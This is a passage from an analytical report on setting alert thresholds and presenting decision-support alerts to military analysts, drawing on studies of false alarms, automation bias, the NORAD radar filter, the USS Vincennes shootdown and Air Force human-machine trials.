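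Computer security centres have far worse ratios. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent corresponded to real attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched the activity the rules were written to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business explanation. The ship with the fouled propeller is the same kind of case, and measuring its speed more accurately wouldn't remove the alert.

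### What long queues do to people

After many false alarms, people may respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers try to avoid misses by setting thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal raises an alarm. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) distinguishes people who respond less because they have too many alerts to handle from those who respond less because they have seen the system make mistakes. Extra staff would help with the workload but wouldn't restore trust in the system.

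Experiments on the subject use "false alarm rate" to mean either the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert or the share of alerts that are false. In the lenient setting above, 1 per cent of harmless ships trigger an alert, and about 95 per cent of alerts are false.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) uses the second meaning. Its participants, recruited at a US university, played junior security analysts and reviewed simulated alarms about "impossible travel", such as one user logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. One group of 25 saw 25 true and 25 false alarms. Another group of 26 saw 7 true and 43 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 86 per cent. Nobody told either group how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

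| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The base rate, rather than worse judgment, could account for most of the drop from 80 to 33 per cent. An analyst who escalates 80 per cent of true alarms and 20 per cent of false ones would make 20 correct escalations and 5 mistaken ones with the first group's alarms, so 80 per cent would be correct. With the second group's alarms, the same analyst would make 5.6 correct and 8.6 mistaken escalations, so only 39 per cent would be correct. Both groups classified about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The extra time is better evidence of a drawback, though some of it may be because false alarms take longer to check, a possibility the paper leaves for further analysis.

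The difference in detection was not statistically significant. The paper notes that an earlier experiment with phishing emails found a drop in detection only at a false-alarm rate of 99 per cent. The lenient queue's rate was lower, at 95 per cent.

A Canadian experiment came closer to naval work. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people from a university, mostly young and none of them trained sonar operators, look for mines in sonar images with help from a simulated recognition system. Half the images contained a mine. The system was right 83 per cent of the time at both of its settings, but the errors differed:

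| Setting | False alarms on 50 images without a mine | Misses on 50 images with a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 |

Before each round, the experimenters told half the participants which setting was in use, using a script that began "your commander has set the sensitivity of the device". The others were not told. Participants in the uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the system reported one, although mines were no more common than before. The informed group's willingness hardly changed, and its members trusted the system more. Trust did not differ significantly between the two settings, contrary to what the cry-wolf effect would predict.

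The aid also did not make people more accurate. After practice, participants were right 84 per cent of the time without it, and 81 and 82 per cent with it. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the high false-alarm setting than in that unaided round. A navy that changes a threshold should therefore tell its analysts and check whether they do better with the software than without it.

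Other evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warnings from both more and less reliable systems, and it cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed similar at different false-alarm rates. The cyber and sonar experiments gave people many real cases in a short time. A naval analyst might go months without seeing one, so the experiments could easily understate how much attention fades.

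### The radar filter over North America

In early 2023, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, publicly changed the threshold of a speed filter on its radar. The filter did not use AI, but it had a similar role because it determined which objects operators saw.

Radar picks up birds and weather as well as aircraft. In the Department of Defense's *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing* (2023), NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, said that operators set "velocity gates" to filter out slow-moving clutter. Lieutenant-General Pelletier told Canada's defence committee (openparliament.ca) that NORAD had cued its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and had also worked on detecting cruise missiles. Both move faster than a balloon, which drifts at roughly the speed of the wind.

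VanHerck testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023) that US intelligence agencies alerted him to a Chinese surveillance balloon on 27 January and that NORAD's radar detected it near Alaska the next day. NORAD had missed earlier Chinese balloons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, VanHerck said the intelligence agencies had found those balloons, and he called NORAD's failure to detect them a "domain awareness gap". The filter is a plausible reason for the earlier misses, but these statements do not establish that it was the only one.

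Fighters shot the balloon down on 4 February. NORAD re-examined its data and adjusted the filter to pick up slower objects with smaller radar reflections. More objects then appeared, and fighters shot down three of them in three days. Pelletier testified that the adjustment "probably" enabled those detections, and warned that it could also produce false contacts from birds or windblown dust. At the Pentagon briefing, Assistant Secretary of Defense Melissa Dalton said that enhanced radar might "at least partly explain" the increase, and the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) repeated this the next day. The caution makes sense because VanHerck also mentioned a heightened state of alert, so people were looking harder at the same time as the filter changed.

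Responding to the new contacts took many aircraft. For the object that fell in Lake Huron, the United States first sent F-15s from Oregon with a tanker from Washington state, and they found nothing in the fading light. The next day's response used fighters from Wisconsin, a tanker from Pittsburgh, a radar aircraft from Oklahoma, and two Canadian fighters with their own tanker. VanHerck considered the object no military threat, although officials worried about danger to civilian aircraft. He told the senators that the military did not recover any of the three objects. Task & Purpose reported that one of them may have been a hobby balloon from the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade.

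VanHerck had standing authority to shoot at an object that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. The slow objects that operators saw after the filter was adjusted did neither, so each required a wider discussion in government while it drifted across the continent. Before widening a filter, a commander should decide who will respond to the additional contacts and how.

### Using more than one threshold

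The watch centre could split alerts into two queues. Ships above the strict threshold would get a ten-minute investigation, and the 181 ships between the strict and lenient thresholds would get a one-minute look. This would take just under eight hours, compared with 35 hours for the lenient setting alone. It could find up to 1.5 more ships a day than the strict setting, but only if a minute is enough to notice what is wrong. The main danger is that nobody will read the second queue on a busy night.

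Setting different thresholds for different areas can work even better if people know where the danger is. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 tracks pass near cables, including those of eight of the ten ships of concern. With the lenient threshold near the cables and the strict one elsewhere, the analyst receives about 47 alerts a day, also just under eight hours of work, and the system misses only 0.8 ships. But an opponent who learns where the strict threshold applies can operate there, and planners lose much of the benefit if they guess wrong about where the danger is.

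Commanders can also vary the threshold with the alert state. An unexplained cable break is a reason to show analysts more ships, because another attack may be more likely and the loss of a second cable more serious. Commanders will need extra staff for the longer queue. They will also need a date for reviewing the change, because the emergency setting may otherwise stay in place after the emergency ends.

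When software ranks ships by score and an analyst works down the list, the analyst's time sets the threshold. If an analyst can investigate 48 ships in an eight-hour shift, the threshold is the 48th ship's score. It rises when traffic is heavy or a colleague is ill, without anyone deciding to accept more misses. On a quiet day, the analyst spends the same eight hours on ships that barely stand out. Ranking is still a sensible way to order a queue, especially one too long to finish, but the commander should decide how far down the list each shift must get and be told when a shift falls short.

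### Who owns the setting

The commander who directs the response to alerts should have authority over the threshold, because that person answers for both the wasted patrols and the missed ships. The commander only needs to specify how many false alarms are worth one extra detection and how many analyst hours are available. Engineers can then find the anomaly score that fits and report how many ships they expect it to miss and how uncertain that estimate is.

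Whoever sets the threshold will have to set it again when the system moves to a new area. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless ships in the Baltic could flag 4 per cent in the English Channel, which would quadruple the false alarms from the same amount of traffic. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing decision-support systems under different operational conditions and telling users where the systems perform well or badly.

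Small exceptions need as much attention as the main threshold. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops alerts in specified circumstances. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7 per cent of exclusions remain in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique, so maintainers do not seem to have prioritised the riskiest ones for review.

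Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 per cent of those that depended on a file's location or name by choosing a suitable filename. A watch centre would create the same weakness if it tried to reduce alerts about trawlers by suppressing them for any ship that reports it is fishing, since a crew can broadcast a false status. An exclusion for trawlers that a patrol or port authority has identified would be harder to abuse.

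Operators should therefore record the old and new values for each change to a threshold or exclusion, along with the reason, who approved it, and its expected effect on false alarms and misses. Each change should also have an expiry date, so that somebody has to renew it or let it lapse. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that nobody is responsible for removing an exclusion, although somebody is responsible for adding it when the noise appears.

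A threshold that is too low is fairly easy to spot. Alerts remain unread at the end of a watch, or analysts close them within seconds and give the same reason each time. A threshold that is too high is harder to spot because it produces a short queue, which looks like success. Operators learn what they missed from other sources, as NORAD did from the intelligence agencies, or from damage such as a broken cable.

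Random checks of unflagged ships won't help much. Under the strict setting, two ships of concern remain among nearly 20,000 unflagged ones, so an analyst who examined 20 at random would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding either. Examining the 20 ships just below the threshold is a better use of the time. The watch centre can also test detection by adding artificial tracks to the live feed, which is cheaper than staging an approach with a real ship. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes a similar method for computer security centres, injecting synthetic attacks and comparing analysts' reports under different configurations. If analysts find eight of ten artificial tracks one month and five the next, the commander should check whether someone changed the settings.

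## Presenting alerts and testing how people use them

Once a ship's score crosses the threshold, the software could show the analyst a red dot, a score of 6.8, a line of text such as "slow for this lane", or a recommendation to send the patrol vessel. The analyst can then rely on the software too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). A navy would like to know which mistake its people make more often, but this is hard to measure, and the most direct military experiment so far is easy to misread.

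### Friend or enemy at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets classified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by comparing each one's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier test rounds and five harder ones, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look. In most test rounds, the cadet answered, received advice from what the experimenters described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer.

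The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. They also described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in an earlier survey in nine countries.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

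| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and third rows show percentages of all the rounds in the first row. This makes 3.9 per cent look better than it is, because the AI was right in about half of those rounds, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background in and beliefs about AI. Its margins of error are fairly wide (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 for the public), but they do not overlap. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

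### What the 45 per cent means

Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The counts suggest a different explanation. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they received correct advice about 258 times and kept their first answer in 229 of those rounds, or 89 per cent. They are unlikely to have refused good advice that often. Most of them had probably already given the right answer, so the advice matched it and they had no reason to change.

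Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, which allows a rough estimate of how many real refusals there were. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, they started with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 rounds and with the wrong one in about 59. They changed their answer in 29 of those 59, which leaves about 30 refusals, or half of the occasions when correct advice contradicted them. By the same assumption, wrong advice contradicted a correct cadet about 199 times and changed the cadet's answer 20 times, or 10 per cent. The cadets would then have been about five times as likely to give way to the AI when it was right as when it was wrong, which is a good result given that the AI was right only half the time.

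This calculation depends heavily on the 77 per cent figure. It is even less reliable for the public, who scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and may have improved once they got used to the task.

Even the 30 refusals would not prove distrust of the system. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's own first answer. A cadet who has checked all three features and is sure of the match might ignore advice from anyone.

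### How far the result carries

The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored much higher on a measure of AI background, yet in the statistical model neither that measure nor the practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. The two surveys also took place in 2022 and 2025, before and after ChatGPT arrived. Three years of using chatbots could easily have changed how people respond to advice from an AI, which is what the experiment measures. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but this does not address how people respond to the advice.

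The participants were also students filling in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They received a little course credit for finishing it, whether or not their answers were right. An officer in a watch centre has radio calls, other ships and a superior to deal with at the same time. (Time pressure in real campaigns is a problem of its own.)

The adviser's poor record may matter more. Military staff would normally work with software that is right far more than half the time, and people probably check a reliable system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The West Point figures could therefore understate how often people would follow bad advice from a reliable system. The experiment also could not test the other kind of automation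 bias, which is failing to act because the software raised no alert.

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, published in a journal in 2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. This is a good argument against treating a one-hour introduction to AI as enough training for staff. The result for people with the most background is less certain, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

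An Australian experiment found no measurable reliance on software labels in decisions to shoot. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached the gunner's colleagues, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

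The labels could have helped, because in one set of clips cadets made far more wrong decisions when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle, and a correct label should prevent that mistake. But the experimenters had warned everyone that labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Because the labels were on screen from the start, nobody knows what each cadet would have thought without them, so a cadet who ignored a correct label looks the same as one who agreed with it.

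### The USS *Vincennes*

Researchers who worry about automation bias and those who worry about its opposite both cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down the Airbus, which was flying to Dubai, and killed 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles at them.

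Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives automation bias as a primary cause of the shootdown and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter icon. Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiry does not support either account.

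Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do this, and that identification still required human judgment. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing instructions required for every track that started in Iran.

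The fighter label came from a sailor who misread a signal. Aircraft reply to radio interrogation with codes, and the airliner was sending only a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. The sailor saw a military code on a separate readout and announced an F-14. According to the inquiry, the sailor had selected the airliner, but the readout kept collecting signals from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew then entered "F-14" into the system, which put the wrong label that Crootof describes on the display.

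The altitude error was stranger. The ship's report afterwards put the aircraft at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and descending, but the ship's tapes showed it close to 13,000 feet, flying at about 385 knots and climbing. One crew member firmly remembered 7,800 feet, which investigators worked out was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

A sailor had reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, though the sailor's console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console, which would also have shown the aircraft climbing. That officer told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Medical experts suggested that the sailor had already decided the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and, under stress, unconsciously distorted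 the data to fit that belief. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

The crew were relying on what they heard from one another rather than on the machine's advice, so this was not automation bias. The inquiry's findings are closer to the other reading, that people rejected correct information from the machine, because correct data were available but did not guide the decision. But Aegis made no recommendation that anyone could reject, and the people who mattered most misread the altitude or never checked it, rather than seeing it and overruling it.

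The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. The captain had an unidentified aircraft closing on his ship, no reply to his warnings and less than five minutes to decide. Crowe pointed out that even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

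In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) gives another explanation for the altitude error. Cox says that the computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, somebody correctly read out the jet's data. The inquiry's timeline does record an operator briefly selecting a track 4474 that was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, but the inquiry's published opinions do not draw Cox's conclusion.

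Cox also describes the captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, whose radar showed the aircraft climbing. He judged it to be an airliner but said nothing because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information. This is the closest thing to automation bias in any of these accounts, and it happened aboard the frigate, not the Aegis ship.

### When a reviewer makes the machine worse

If the investigators were right, the crew and Aegis together did worse than the captain might have done with the computer's data alone. The same can happen in much calmer work.

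Suppose the watch centre's software sorts 1,000 cases into "escalate" and "ignore" and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks all of them, corrects 40 of the 100 errors, and wrongly overrules 45 of the 900 correct answers. Together they get 895 right, five fewer than the software alone, even though the reviewer caught two in five errors and overruled only one in twenty correct answers.

The result depends on how good the software is. With *a* as the software's accuracy, *g* as the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *b* as the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils, the reviewer raises accuracy only when

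*g* / *b* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

At 90 per cent accuracy, the right-hand side is 9. The reviewer manages 40 per cent divided by 5 per cent, which is 8. Here is the same reviewer with three different systems:

| Software alone, correct out of 1,000 | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

As the software improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more chances to override a correct answer. When there are only two possible answers, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here 40 out of 85 (47 per cent) were right, so the overrides lowered accuracy.

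The navy may still have good reason to keep the reviewer, because accuracy gives every error the same weight. If the software recommended strikes and all 85 overrides were vetoes, the reviewer would have stopped 40 wrongful strikes and 45 justified ones. Those vetoes are worthwhile overall if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.13 times (45/40) as bad as a missed justified one, and it is usually far worse.

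Experiments suggest that the net loss is common. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39), but unlikely to be due to chance. In the sonar experiment on threshold settings, people using the aid were slightly less accurate than either people or the aid alone.

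When people were better at a task than the AI, adding the AI tended to improve their results, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. Combining people and AI also led to losses on tasks that involved making decisions and gains on tasks that involved creating content.

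Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, more human-AI pairs will now do worse than the AI alone. But few of the experiments resembled a military headquarters, where the person often knows things the software can't access, such as what a port authority said by telephone yesterday. That is a good reason to expect people to contribute there, but their contribution still needs to be measured.

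### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three trials of AI with its battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle. It calls the trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. After the first, the colonel in charge said that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decision quality, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The second and third trials produced numbers that need careful interpretation.

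In the second, in July 2025, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times more options than human-only teams, and accuracy on par with people. It adds that one adjustment "would have raised" the validity of one system's recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, but this is a projection.

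Major General Robert Claude, who took part for the Space Force, gave different figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the machine produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. The two sets of figures may measure different things. By Claude's figures, the machine's advantage was greater in speed than in the number of options. He also said that not all of the machine's options were viable, and gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

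Participants in the third trial, who included Canadian and British operators, had to produce whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and escorts. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and the best-performing software reached 97 per cent.

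This comparison favours the software because it sets the best machine result against typical human performance. Henley does not give the number of plans or say who judged them. Much of the simulation also lacked weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. Since the software had mishandled weather in Claude's example, the 97 per cent figure could be too high for a real operation. The organisers saw no hallucinations, and Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning software made subtle errors.

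The second trial compared people working alone with people using the software, but the published accuracy figures only compare the software with people, so they don't show how accurate people are when they use it. The trials are therefore good evidence that software can draft plans very quickly, but weaker evidence that the drafts are good, and they don't show whether an officer under pressure picks the good ones.

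There is some reason for optimism. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. Working from a starting point is closer to creating content than to accepting or rejecting an alert, and results in the pooled experiments were better for creating content. Overriding the system is also less risky with plans, because an officer who throws out a good plan still has the others, whereas an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may lose the ship.

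Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes a later trial in the series, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. The laboratory's lead for the trial used workload data to argue that good software can free up an operator's attention. But lower workload could mean either that the software took over tedious work or that people had stopped checking the software.

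### What to put on the screen

Researchers have tested few display choices on military staff, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. The best-supported choice is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, including asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a navy that chooses software based on operators' preferences may choose badly.

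The case for explanations is weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the watch centre, an explanation such as "slow for this lane" might reassure an analyst without helping. Showing the ship's declared status, and its track beside those of similar ships, would probably be better because it would give the analyst something to check.

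Information about reliability changes behaviour. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. The description made hardly any difference to the public. The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the difference between the conditions is safer to quote than the rates themselves. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not have made anyone more accurate. A navy should still tell its analysts how reliable the software is, as long as it has tested the software and the description is true.

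It seems to matter much less whether people think advice comes from a machine or a person. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time when they thought the advice came from an AI and 6.1 per cent when they thought it came from a human analyst, which is no real difference.

After the *Vincennes*, investigators and reviewers asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large shared display, with the word "ascending" or "descending", and to look into making the signal readout follow the selected aircraft. These ideas came from one accident, not an experiment, but the changes would be cheap and address the errors directly. The watch centre's display could likewise show whether a ship is slowing down or speeding up, so that nobody has to work it out from two numbers. If Cox is right about the track numbers, the software should also avoid reusing one for a new ship during the same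 watch.

### A test for the watch centre

A navy can find out how its analysts use its software with a fairly simple test. The test needs a set of tracks with known answers, which could combine resolved past alerts with artificial tracks of ships behaving dangerously. For each track, the analyst writes down "escalate" or "ignore", sees the software's answer, and then gives a final answer. The test should include some cases where the software is wrong.

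Suppose analysts work through 400 tracks, and the software is right on 360:

| First view | Software | Tracks | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 288 | 288 |
| Wrong | Right | 72 | 54 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

Analysts alone got 320 right, the software alone got 360, and analysts using the software got 362. The combined score was only two higher than the software's because the analysts corrected 20 of its errors but overrode 18 of its correct answers.

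The analyst and the software disagreed only in the two middle rows. In those rows, analysts followed wrong advice in 12 of 32 cases (38 per cent) and refused correct advice in 18 of 72 (25 per cent). Calculating either rate requires the analyst's first view. Counting every unchanged answer as a refusal, as in the West Point analysis, would give 306 refusals of correct advice instead of 18.

With only 32 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 54 per cent, rather than exactly 38. Narrowing that range to ten points either way would take about 90 cases in which the software is wrong and the analyst starts out right. At the rates above, analysts would have to work through more than 1,100 tracks to produce that many. Planting extra software errors would reduce the number of tracks needed, but if analysts see the software fail too often, they will stop trusting it, and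 the test will no longer reflect normal work. It is better to plant a few errors in each session and spread the test over several months.

Planted errors belong in replays and exercises. If a navy puts one in the live feed, a supervisor has to know about it and withdraw it before anyone sends a boat.

The test should also include dangerous ships that the software failed to flag, mixed in with ordinary traffic on the analyst's chart. This would measure the kind of automation bias that West Point could not measure. Since writing down a first view may itself make people more careful, a second group should review the same tracks in the usual way, with the software's answer visible from the start. If the first group does clearly better, the navy has a reason to require analysts to write down a first view, at least for alerts that could lead to the use of force.

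Where analysts override the software matters more than the totals. They might correct most of its errors on cargo ships, where they have radio logs to consult, but change correct answers to wrong ones on trawlers. The navy could then ask them to concentrate on cargo ships while it finds out what is misleading them about trawlers. It should repeat the test whenever engineers update the software. If an update raised the software's accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent, the reviewer in the earlier example would go from a net loss of five correct answers in a thousand to a net loss of 41, even while overriding right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

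## Judging what an alert means

An analyst who investigates the slow ship has to work out its operational significance and explain it to a commander. Experienced staff often do this in one go, which makes it hard to find the mistake afterwards. They can instead work through six questions:

1. Is the observation real?
2. What explanations fit it?
3. Which of those explanations would matter to the mission?
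4. What evidence would separate them?
5. What does waiting for that evidence cost?
6. What would acting wrongly cost?

### The slow ship, step by step

The ship's position comes from its own broadcast, so the analyst first looks for the ship on radar. The analyst also checks whether nearby ships are reporting strange positions, which would suggest jamming. If radar shows the same track, the ship really is moving slowly, and there are at least four possible explanations.

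| Explanation | What else the analyst would expect | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled propeller or engine fault | Drifting with wind and current, or stopped at anchor | Radio call to the master, the ship's owner |
| Waiting for a berth | A changed arrival time, other ships waiting | Port authority |
| Careless crew dragging an anchor | Steady movement with the chain down | Patrol aircraft, underwater microphone |
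| Crew cutting the cable on purpose | The same, perhaps with earlier passes over the cable | The same, plus ownership and past voyages |

The immediate response to a dragging anchor is to warn the ship and send a patrol vessel, whether the dragging is accidental or deliberate. Intent matters later, when the government decides whether to board the ship, prosecute the crew or accuse another state. The analyst can therefore raise the alarm without settling the hardest question, which is whether the crew meant to do it.

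Some checks are far more useful than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 alerts like this one, 950 have a harmless cause, 40 involve a careless crew and 10 involve a deliberate attack. The table shows how many cases of each kind would produce each of two further observations. The rates are invented but plausible.

| | Harmless | Careless | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 950 | 40 | 10 |
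| Master answers the radio and reports engine trouble | 855 (90%) | 20 (50%) | 9 (90%) |
| Aircraft sees the chain down while the ship moves at 3 knots | 19 (2%) | 36 (90%) | 9 (90%) |

The radio call leaves the chance of a deliberate attack at 1 per cent (9 in 884), because a saboteur would also have a reassuring story ready. Seeing the chain raises the chance of danger to the cable from 5 per cent to 70 per cent (45 in 64). The strength of each observation as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. For an attack against a harmless cause, the ratio is 45 for the chain and 1 for the radio call. An observation with a ratio of 1 does not support either explanation over the other, however well it fits them.

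Waiting for more evidence also carries risk. A ship one nautical mile from the cable and heading for it at 3 knots will arrive in 20 minutes, so an aircraft that needs 40 minutes will get there too late to prevent damage. The commander can send the patrol vessel before the evidence is complete, because a probability of 5 per cent is already above the break-even probability of 2 per cent in the earlier example, and the vessel can turn back. Boarding a foreign ship by mistake is harder to undo and firing on one is irreversible, so those decisions need much stronger evidence.

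### What people can add

The commander may know things missing from the detector's data, such as the purpose of the mission or that a neighbouring government wants a pretext to complain about a boarding. Someone on the staff may have spent ten years studying how the adversary's navy uses civilian ships. People also have to decide how much risk to an innocent crew is acceptable to protect a cable, which is a question of values.

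Knowledge of the adversary matters because past data are a poor guide to an opponent who changes tactics. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes risk, where history gives usable probabilities, from uncertainty, where neither the outcomes nor their probabilities are reliably known. Assuming "10 deliberate attacks" in the table above treats sabotage as a risk, but that number is a guess because there are so few real cases. An officer who knows what the adversary wants may be able to estimate it better.

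In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on ground combat experience to argue for human judgment. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to infer which. But Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, also describes a mistaken judgment. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. The three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, since soldiers who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one.

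Experts also resemble the detector more than the argument implies. Ogîgău-Neamțiu cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced commanders size up a situation by matching it to ones they already know. This is fast, but it can fail when the new situation differs in a crucial way that isn't obvious.

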